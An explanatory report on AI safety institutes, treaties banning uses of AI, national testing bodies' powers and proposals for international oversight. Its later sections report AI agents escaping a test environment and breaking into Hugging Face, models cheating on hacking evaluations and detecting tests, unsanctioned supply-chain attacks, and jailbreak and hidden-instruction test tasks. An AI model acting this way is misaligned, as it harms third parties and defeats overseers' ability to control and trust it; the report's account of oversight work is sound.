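# AI safety institutes and treaties that ban uses of AI

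## What treaties, safety institutes and bans on uses of AI are

Governments can govern artificial intelligence (AI) across borders mainly through AI safety institutes and treaties. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Several now have other names, such as "security institute". Treaties are agreements that bind the states that join them, and some proposed treaties would ban particular uses of AI. The main negotiation over such a ban has run for more than ten years and concerns autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. In November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the states taking part gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding.

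### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a United Nations treaty that sets the rules for making treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". An agreement called a convention, charter or protocol is still a treaty if the states behind it meant to create legal rights and duties.

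Diplomats negotiate a treaty's text and then adopt it, which fixes its form and content but does not yet bind any state. Adoption normally requires the consent of every state that helped draw up the text. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

States then sign the treaty. A signature can bind a state if the treaty gives it that effect, but where ratification has to follow, signing only shows that the state is willing to continue the process of joining. In the meantime, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. A government that signed a weapons ban and began mass-producing the weapon while its parliament debated ratification would probably breach this duty.

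A state consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires, as the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. A joining state may also attach a reservation, a statement that it will not apply certain provisions, if the treaty allows this and the reservation is compatible with the treaty's purpose.

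Even then, the treaty may not be in force. Most multilateral treaties enter into force only after a fixed number of states have consented, and some require certain states to be among them. Drafters who fear that an AI ban would be ineffective without the leading AI powers could require their consent, but those powers could then prevent the treaty from taking effect. The process can take years. The Vienna Convention, for example, was adopted in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

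The parties to a treaty in force must carry it out in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. A treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it, although a treaty rule can become customary international law, which can bind states outside the treaty. A party can withdraw under any terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no withdrawal terms, the Vienna Convention permits withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice.

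### Protocols, declarations and resolutions

In treaty law, a protocol is a treaty attached to an earlier one. It can amend or supplement the earlier treaty, or add specific duties to a general framework, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances did for a convention concluded two years before. An optional protocol needs its own ratification, so some parties to the original treaty can take on further duties without binding the rest. Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons want a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties.

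A political declaration, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, states what governments intend but creates no legal duty. A document called a declaration can still be a treaty, as the 1984 Joint Declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong is. Diplomats sometimes call a non-legal commitment "politically binding", and *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) uses that phrase for the alternative to a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons. A government that breaks such a commitment may lose standing with other governments, but it has not broken the law of treaties.

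Resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, are recommendations. Only the Security Council can adopt resolutions that may be binding, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. A large vote in the Assembly is evidence of what governments will support in public. On 29 October 2026, for instance, 163 countries voted for a resolution that placed no treaty obligation on them. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, cites the resolution as a sign of broad political support for international controls on AI weapons.

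### The consensus rule

Under a consensus rule, a decision fails if any participating state formally objects. Consensus is a weaker condition than unanimity because a delegation can dislike a text, record its reservations and still let the decision through, as delegations often do at the UN. UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on international trade law, collected the UN's legal opinions on the subject. According to those opinions, states can adopt a decision by consensus without fully agreeing on its substance, provided none formally objects.

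One state's objection can veto a decision only if the body has no way to put it to a vote. Most UN bodies usually decide by consensus but can vote when a state objects. About 80 per cent of General Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, but any member can ask for a vote. Resolutions on important questions then need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and the rest need a simple majority. According to a United Nations legal opinion, the Assembly cannot change those majorities because the UN Charter sets them.

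Where consensus is the only permitted method, participants can't settle a disagreement by voting, so one of them can "hold the others to ransom", in a phrase that UNCITRAL quotes. The CCW works this way. In November 2026 the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the opening of negotiations on a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. Drafters also water down passages in advance when they expect an objection.

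There is still a case for the rule. States that have negotiated a text in detail and accepted it are more likely to carry it out than states that lost a vote. This argument has some force for a weapons ban, because an outvoted military power would decline to ratify the treaty, and the treaty would not bind it.

When a veto blocks a treaty in one forum, willing states can take it to another. In March 2013 Syria, Iran and North Korea blocked the draft Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. A few days later the UN General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, as the legal commentary *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* recounts. The vote settled the treaty's text, but each state still had to decide whether to join.

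### How developers make and release AI systems

The way developers build AI affects what a treaty could sensibly prohibit. To make a model that recognises what is in a photograph, developers train it on a large collection of pictures instead of writing rules for what a truck looks like. When the model gives a wrong answer, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strengths of the connections between its "neurons", which are simple processing units arranged in layers. After enough adjustments, the early layers detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these to pick out faces or objects. Anyone can copy the trained weights like other computer data, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them.

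The most advanced systems are general-purpose models, which can write text and computer code, produce images and operate software. Developers make them in much the same way. They first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers later fine-tune the model, training it further on a narrower set of data, such as X-ray images, to improve it at one kind of task. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than pre-training.

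"Compute" is short for computing power, measured in operations or chips. Pre-training needs so much of it that policies restricting access to chips affect that stage especially. Improvements in AI now depend somewhat less on pre-training compute. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 of these outputs. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the state of the art, but it helps capabilities spread. Developers also now get more of their gains from giving models extra compute while they answer questions, which a count of training operations does not include.

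Developers turn a trained model into an AI system by combining it with other software, such as a chat window, content filters or web access. Deployment means putting that system to use, either inside the company or with customers. Many developers keep the model's weights on computers they control and let customers send requests over the internet, which allows the developers to watch for misuse, correct faults and block users.

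Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which is called open-weight release. Researchers and poorer countries benefit greatly, because they can study and adapt models they could never afford to train. But the release is irreversible. A hosting site can take down its copy, which deters casual users, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines. Users can also fine-tune a model to remove the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Theft of weights would have similar effects, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

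### What a ban can prohibit

An image-recognition model that sorts holiday photographs could pick targets for a drone after some fine-tuning on aerial pictures, if it were connected to the drone's camera and controls. Much of what it had learned about edges, shapes and objects would be useful for both tasks.

A use ban prohibits an application of AI, whatever system performs it. For example, states might agree that no weapon may attack people selected by image recognition unless a human operator decides on the attack. Using image recognition to sort photo albums would stay legal, as would the research behind it. But the difference between lawful and unlawful use may then lie in the surrounding software and the orders given to soldiers, and not be detectable in the model's weights. The United States has reportedly used AI to identify targets in the Middle East, which, as Swissinfo notes, does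 not rule out human control. The same model could propose a target to an officer or trigger the strike itself.

Diplomats have run into a version of this problem in the autonomous weapons talks, which officially concern "lethal" systems. Bruun and colleagues report that most states wanted to drop the word, and that some of them argued lethality is an effect of how people use a weapon, not an inherent trait of the weapon.

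A capability ban would prohibit AI systems that can do a certain thing, whether or not anyone uses them to do it. For example, a rule could ban any model that can find individual people in aerial video with more than a stated accuracy. Nobody would have to prove what the owner intended, but the rule would apply to mountain-rescue drones as well as weapons, and it would require a reliable test. Developers cannot always predict which abilities will emerge in training. Results from structured tests, or evaluations, do not reliably carry over to real conditions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Fine-tuning can also give a model an ability that it lacked when it was tested.

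A development ban prohibits building or training a kind of system, whatever its purpose. It might forbid training image-recognition models on pictures of military vehicles, or training general-purpose models with more than a set amount of compute. Its great advantage is that it applies before there are any weights to copy, publish or steal, but it also rules out harmless and useful applications. A blanket ban would be unworkable for ordinary image recognition, because the models are already widespread and small teams can make them. It is more plausible for systems that need a data centre full of scarce chips.

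### Why proposals pair institutes with treaties

Staff at an AI safety institute can find that a model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon, or that the model's safeguards fail under a certain kind of attack, and publish the method so that others can repeat the test. The finding does not oblige any foreign government to act. A treaty creates such an obligation, but signing one does not establish whether a given model exceeds the treaty's limits. If a limit is defined by capability, somebody has to measure that capability, which is the most direct reason to combine treaties with safety institutes.

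Treaties are also slow to change. Parties can amend a treaty only by a new agreement, and under the default rules of the Vienna Convention, a party that does not accept the amendment stays bound only by the old text. A numerical threshold written into a treaty could be out of date before the treaty enters into force. Drafters can avoid some of this delay by putting the general duty in the treaty and leaving the test methods to a technical body that can revise them every few months.

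Institutes can also start testing before there is any agreement to enforce. Governments may pick the wrong measures if they legislate early, or act too late if they wait for conclusive evidence. Testing gives them evidence in the meantime, which negotiators can use to decide what to prohibit.

Safety institutes are less suited to supporting a treaty that bans a use of AI. Laboratory tests can show what an image-recognition model can identify, but not whether an officer approved a particular strike. A national institute also answers to one government, so a rival state has little reason to accept the results of tests it could neither run nor watch.

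## National AI safety institutes and their powers

Most AI safety institutes are research organisations with no regulatory powers. Their staff test AI models, look for ways to make them safer, write guidance on good testing, advise their own governments and exchange findings with institutes abroad. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does all of this as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI says its staff test leading models before and after release, brief policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and support outside research with more than £15 million in grants. Testing is the hardest of these jobs for a government because it requires engineers whom AI companies also want to hire, a great deal of compute, and access to unreleased models.

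Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The British institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year. The American institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate AI companies. By early February 2024, AISI had hired 23 researchers and begun testing models before their release. That April, the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access. Other governments have since set up institutes, and the international network of institutes now has ten members, including the EU, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

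### One evaluation from start to finish

On 19 November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. Newer models are far more capable, but institutes still get access to unreleased models in much the same way.

The test needed Anthropic's consent, because no law required Anthropic or OpenAI to take part in testing. The US institute had announced research and testing agreements with both companies in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and the British institute had its own voluntary arrangements.

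The testers covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. They also tested older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, because a score by itself does not show whether a new model adds to the danger. A new model adds less danger if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere.

The test results suggest that the new Sonnet was modestly better than older models, though perhaps no better at hacking. In the American hacking tests, the model had to break into an isolated computer system and find a hidden piece of text. It solved 32.5 per cent of the challenges, against 35 per cent for o1-preview. In another set of tasks, it had to make a machine-learning model faster or more accurate, with scores ranging from 0 per cent for no improvement to 100 per cent for the most that humans had achieved. The new Sonnet averaged 57 per cent, against 48 per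 cent for the best older model. It also solved 66 per cent of the British institute's software engineering problems, against 64 per cent for the best older model.

Testers tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to override a model's refusals, and in most cases the model gave answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

That result had no automatic consequences. The institutes had set no pass mark, and they could not have blocked the model's release if it had failed one. Anthropic had released it on 22 October, four weeks before the findings were public. An institute can only tell its own government and the company about a bad result, and hope that the company fixes the problem. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, similarly describes the agreements as supporting information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements".

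Testing has grown much since then. By December 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. It could still jailbreak all of them, although doing so took 40 times longer than two years earlier, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weakened or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. Experts from other parts of the US government may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities, so outsiders see only part of what the centre learns.

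Test results have become harder to interpret. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. It has also found that models solve harder tasks when given more compute, so a low score may only mean that the testers stopped too early.

### How seven bodies compare

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can compel and punish developers. The other bodies in the table below depend on cooperation, although in South Korea and China another part of the state has legal powers over AI companies.

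| Body | Legal basis | Resources | Access to models | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a ministry, founded without a statute | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | Voluntary agreements | None |
| US centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | Unit of the Commerce Department | $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements | None |
| EU AI Office | The AI Act | Over 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand information and evaluate models | Can restrict or recall models and impose fines |
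| Japan AI Safety Institute | Part of a government information-technology agency | Staff from several ministries and agencies | Voluntary cooperation | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | University centre that the government designated | S$50 million for the host centre from 2022 | Voluntary cooperation | None |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | Part of a state research institute | About 30 staff planned at its 2024 launch | Voluntary cooperation | None of its own; the science ministry can investigate and fine |
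| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of existing research bodies | Members' own staff and funds | Members' own arrangements | None of its own; the internet regulator can block services |

The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which are separate from the Act's bans on some uses of AI. Its powers over those models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

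Under the Act, the Office normally begins by asking for documents. If those do not settle the matter, it can demand access to the model and either evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the company to reduce a risk. In September 2026 the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" it could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could work for a model that runs on the company's own computers, but not for open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

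The institutes in Asia are closer to the British pattern but have less money. Japan set up its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency in February 2024, and the staff have concentrated on guidance, such as manuals for evaluating a model and for probing it with simulated attacks. A few months later, Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. Its researchers work on testing whole AI systems, including the software around a model, and wrote a paper on the subject for the Network, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

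South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The country's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026. The science ministry enforces the law, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small sum for a leading developer.

China's counterpart, an association that studies catastrophic risks, appeared in February 2025. It brings together universities, laboratories and government-linked research institutes, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents them in discussions abroad. But a separate organisation, the Cyberspace Administration of China, regulates the internet and decides whether many chatbots can launch. Companies must submit a security assessment and register their models before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The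 regulator's main concern has been what chatbots say, including about politics.

### New names in London and Washington

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They also created a team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on studying criminal misuse of AI.

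The institute's work changed less than its name. Crime became more prominent, and AISI has since published research on fraud and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. But its staff still study how chatbots persuade people and whether they misinform voters, subjects only loosely related to national security in the narrow sense. They also still work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects under an alignment programme with £27 million in total funding.

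In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that earlier policy had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre was to serve as the industry's main government contact for testing, examine foreign AI systems, and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. It renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

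Pre-release testing continued under the new name, with more attention to foreign rivals. In July 2026, for example, the American and British bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. Measuring hacking ability is ordinary safety testing, and the result is also useful to a government worried about competition with China.

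On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The American institute has now been renamed a second time, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's practical troubles matter more than its name. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, says that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his successor resigned after a few months. According to the same report, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The report also puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's and says that officials had asked its staff to report informally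 to a White House office. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

Meanwhile, the White House had given much of the responsibility for pre-release testing to other agencies. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, it asked AI companies to let the government assess their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of the work, and requires them to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISSI's parent.

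The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finished the detailed framework in August but had still not released it in September. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes a further voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with Trump later that month, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

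### Should testers have the power to stop a release?

Voluntary testing can start quickly. The British institute was testing unreleased models about three months after its launch. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, more than two years after the British institute began testing.

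Expertise is another advantage. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A regulator could also hire such people, but they may prefer research to compliance work, and AISI's founders organised it like a start-up.

Institutes also depend on the trust of companies, which have given them unreleased models and switched off safeguards for them. A company that expected the process to end in a fine would probably send every request through its lawyers. A legal duty to give access would partly solve this, but it could not easily compel engineers to explain where a model's weak points are, and institutes often benefit most from help they didn't think to request.

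Companies decide whether voluntary testing happens at all, which version of a model the testers see, and for how long. An institute that embarrasses a company may get less access to its next model, and it has no remedy if that happens. Some staff have worked for the companies they now examine and may want to go back. Even if everyone acts in good faith, testers who need a company's cooperation every few months have a reason to be tactful.

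AISI seems willing to publish findings that reflect badly on AI companies. In September 2026, for instance, it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on), and had done so more often than the company's earlier models. Institutes can also test a model after release without permission, at least if it is open-weight. Both points partly answer the criticism that institutes depend on the companies. But outsiders cannot judge the findings that an institute keeps private, and the companies control access before release, when a warning is most valuable.

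An institute also depends on its own government. ABC News reports that some critics of the new arrangement in Washington fear officials could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Because the centre has stopped publishing, it is hard to tell who is right. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which could be evidence that its tests are useful or a sign that companies like being tested by a body with no power to fail them.

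Defenders of institutes without blocking powers reasonably argue that the tests are not good enough to carry legal weight. If models cheat on tests, and if scores depend on how much compute the tester allows, a company could contest almost any pass mark in court. A government might also want to separate the scientists who measure a risk from the officials who decide what to do about it, so that testers have no reason to defend an earlier decision. But one agency can do both jobs. America's car safety regulator, for example, runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets binding standards.

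The weakness of today's tests is a good argument against automatically banning models at some score, but a poor one against giving governments the power to delay a release. A government could have legal authority to hold back a release for 30 days while testers investigate an alarming result, and it would not need a precise threshold to do so. Under the American order, companies are already asked for that much time, but they can refuse.

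Technically skilled institutes can still run unsafe tests. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents at the British institute (AISI) took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report, then tightened the security of its evaluations and investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. AISI deserves credit for the disclosure, but the incident weakens the assumption that a government laboratory is a safe place to test dangerous abilities. Any law that gave institutes more access would need to specify who inspects them.

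### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The White House said it was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*).

OpenAI investigated its own agents and published a technical report in late August. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation, relying on what OpenAI was willing to provide. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, objected that these outside auditors had only "limited visibility" into what led to and followed the attack. He opened an inquiry in September and asked OpenAI to provide, by 1 October, internal messages, technical information and the reasoning behind its leaders'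 decisions (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published the details.

Neither CAISSI nor the British institute had the power to make OpenAI hand over records, though either could have offered help or asked to see the evidence. American police and prosecutors could treat the break-in as a possible computer crime. But a criminal inquiry is meant to determine whether somebody broke the law, and it would not necessarily establish whether the company's other models were likely to do the same thing.

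The EU AI Office was the only one of the seven bodies with a plausible power to investigate, but it did not yet have that power in July. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. It questioned OpenAI because of the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic because a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had reviewed the documents the companies volunteered and judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which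 summarises a Euronews report.

The Office's legal position is uncertain because lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agents were in a test. The Commission would have a stronger case if the agents ran on a model that was already on sale in Europe. If the exemption applies, the Office can recall a product from European customers but may have no power over an unreleased model that causes damage from inside the developer's laboratory.

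## From a network of institutes to an international agency

National institutes pool their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The Network has no inspectors and cannot give orders to its members or AI companies. Since 2023, researchers, company founders and diplomats have proposed stronger international bodies. Governments could try to build one from the Network, or they could start at the United Nations, which now has a scientific panel and a regular conference on AI.

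### Ten members and a change of name

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

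In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and removed "safety" from the Network's name. Britain became the Network's coordinator and led the drafting of shared guidance in 2026. The British science ministry, DSIT, said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Officials also presented better testing as a way to build trust, so that more people and businesses would adopt AI. The new name implies a more limited commitment than the old one. Members measure what AI systems can do, and each government decides for itself what is safe enough.

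### Joint tests

Members ran their first joint test in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next one in February 2025, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The main lesson from both was that small changes in method can greatly change the results.

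The largest exercise so far, published in July 2025, was about AI agents, which are models that use software tools and take a series of steps on their own. The participant list includes every member except the United States, although the testers used the American centre's version of one set of hacking challenges.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The testers assembled about 160 tasks in English, mostly from public collections, and translated them into eight other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that required the agent to open a file containing a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. A few tested whether the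 agent was careful, for example by asking it to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data moved.

The two models tested as agents passed an average of 46 per cent and 23 per cent of the tasks across the languages. In the earlier language exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best pass rates were about 99 per cent. The gap probably overstates the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The testers also ran each model only once in each language, and a difference of two percentage points was equivalent to about three tasks.

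Two further models graded the agents' work, and people fluent in each language checked the grades. The grading models disagreed with the humans in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and were usually more lenient. In one task, the agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the grading models classified the request as harmless. The humans sometimes disagreed with each other too, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it first.

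For the hacking tests, staff in Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on the same challenges, changing one setting at a time. More randomness in the output made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process in an attempt added almost no successes, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cautions that stronger models might behave differently. UK AISI's other work has found that raising this limit improves scores in hacking tests. Agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so these faults may explain some of the low scores.

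South Korea and Singapore followed this with a test of their own. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* examined whether agents could do customer-service and office work without leaking sensitive data.

### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published a list of points that its members agreed on and that few scientists would object to. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and allow for differences between languages and cultures.

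The same publication, which AISI posted for the Network, listed five questions that the members and the AI industry had not settled:

- Should every test rest on a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators measure first when they lack time and money?
- How much should they publish, if the details could help somebody reproduce a dangerous ability?
- How far should evaluators standardise their reports?
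- How should they test a whole AI system, including the software around the model?

Some members have since offered answers. The Canadian institute argued for openness about aims and methods, but would withhold jailbreak details and sensitive test material on hacking or chemical and biological weapons. The French institute recommended starting with the decision a test will inform, and running cheap tests first to see whether expensive ones are worthwhile.

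The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), when members met in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can grade. Evaluators usually have to adjust their instructions to get a model to perform at its best, but if they do this on the same questions that produce the final score, the score will be too high. Members therefore suggest using a handful of questions for exploration and 70 to 80 per cent for adjustment, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the end.

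The members also want evaluators to read transcripts for signs of cheating and to report any sign that a model has detected that it is being tested. A model may detect a test without any mention of it in the transcript, and the members acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure whether this has happened.

The guidance leaves out the interpretation of results, agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, estimates of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they couldn't do with an internet search. A treaty on dangerous AI would depend heavily on these kinds of work. Members plan to address agents next.

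### Proposals for a stronger body

The best-known proposal is an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, put it forward in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). The agency would cover only projects above some threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed their models. It would concentrate on risks to human survival and leave national governments to decide questions such as what a chatbot may say. The proposal did not settle which states would belong. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in June 2023 that he favoured such an agency, but that only member states could create it.

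In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive body, an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or models. Each state would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the state's rules and oversight met an international standard, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation regulators instead of airlines. Any state could seek a certificate. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips.

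Certification would require less access to company secrets, because foreign officials would mostly examine a regulator's work. The trade penalty would also give a reluctant state a reason to join. But the penalty would be very hard to apply once companies everywhere use AI to write software and design products, because almost any import could have been made partly with an uncertified model. And a certificate would be only as reliable as the national regulator that issued it, which may want its own country's companies to win.

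*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) suggests that governments do research together through an AI Safety Project inspired by CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. States would support the project, companies would give it access to advanced models, and it would have enough compute and engineers for large-scale safety research. It would have no regulatory power. One drawback is that it could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most dangerous systems.

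Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). They proposed a laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. In principle, this would end the race between companies, but it requires far more trust between governments than an inspectorate does. It would also concentrate the technology in one place, where a single mistake or a takeover by one faction could be disastrous.

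The most modest idea was a scientific panel, loosely modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that would tell all governments what researchers know. A UN advisory body recommended one in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), along with a regular policy dialogue. The body suggested that states might need an institution with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious, but did not propose creating one immediately. Of these ideas, the UN has so far set up only the panel and the dialogue.

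### The UN's panel and dialogue

The General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025. Early in 2026, it appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on the Secretary-General's recommendation. They serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. UN officials support the panel but cannot direct its scientific work or veto its findings. The panel must make its reports useful to policymakers without prescribing policy. Its remit excludes military AI, so it has no role in the negotiations on autonomous weapons.

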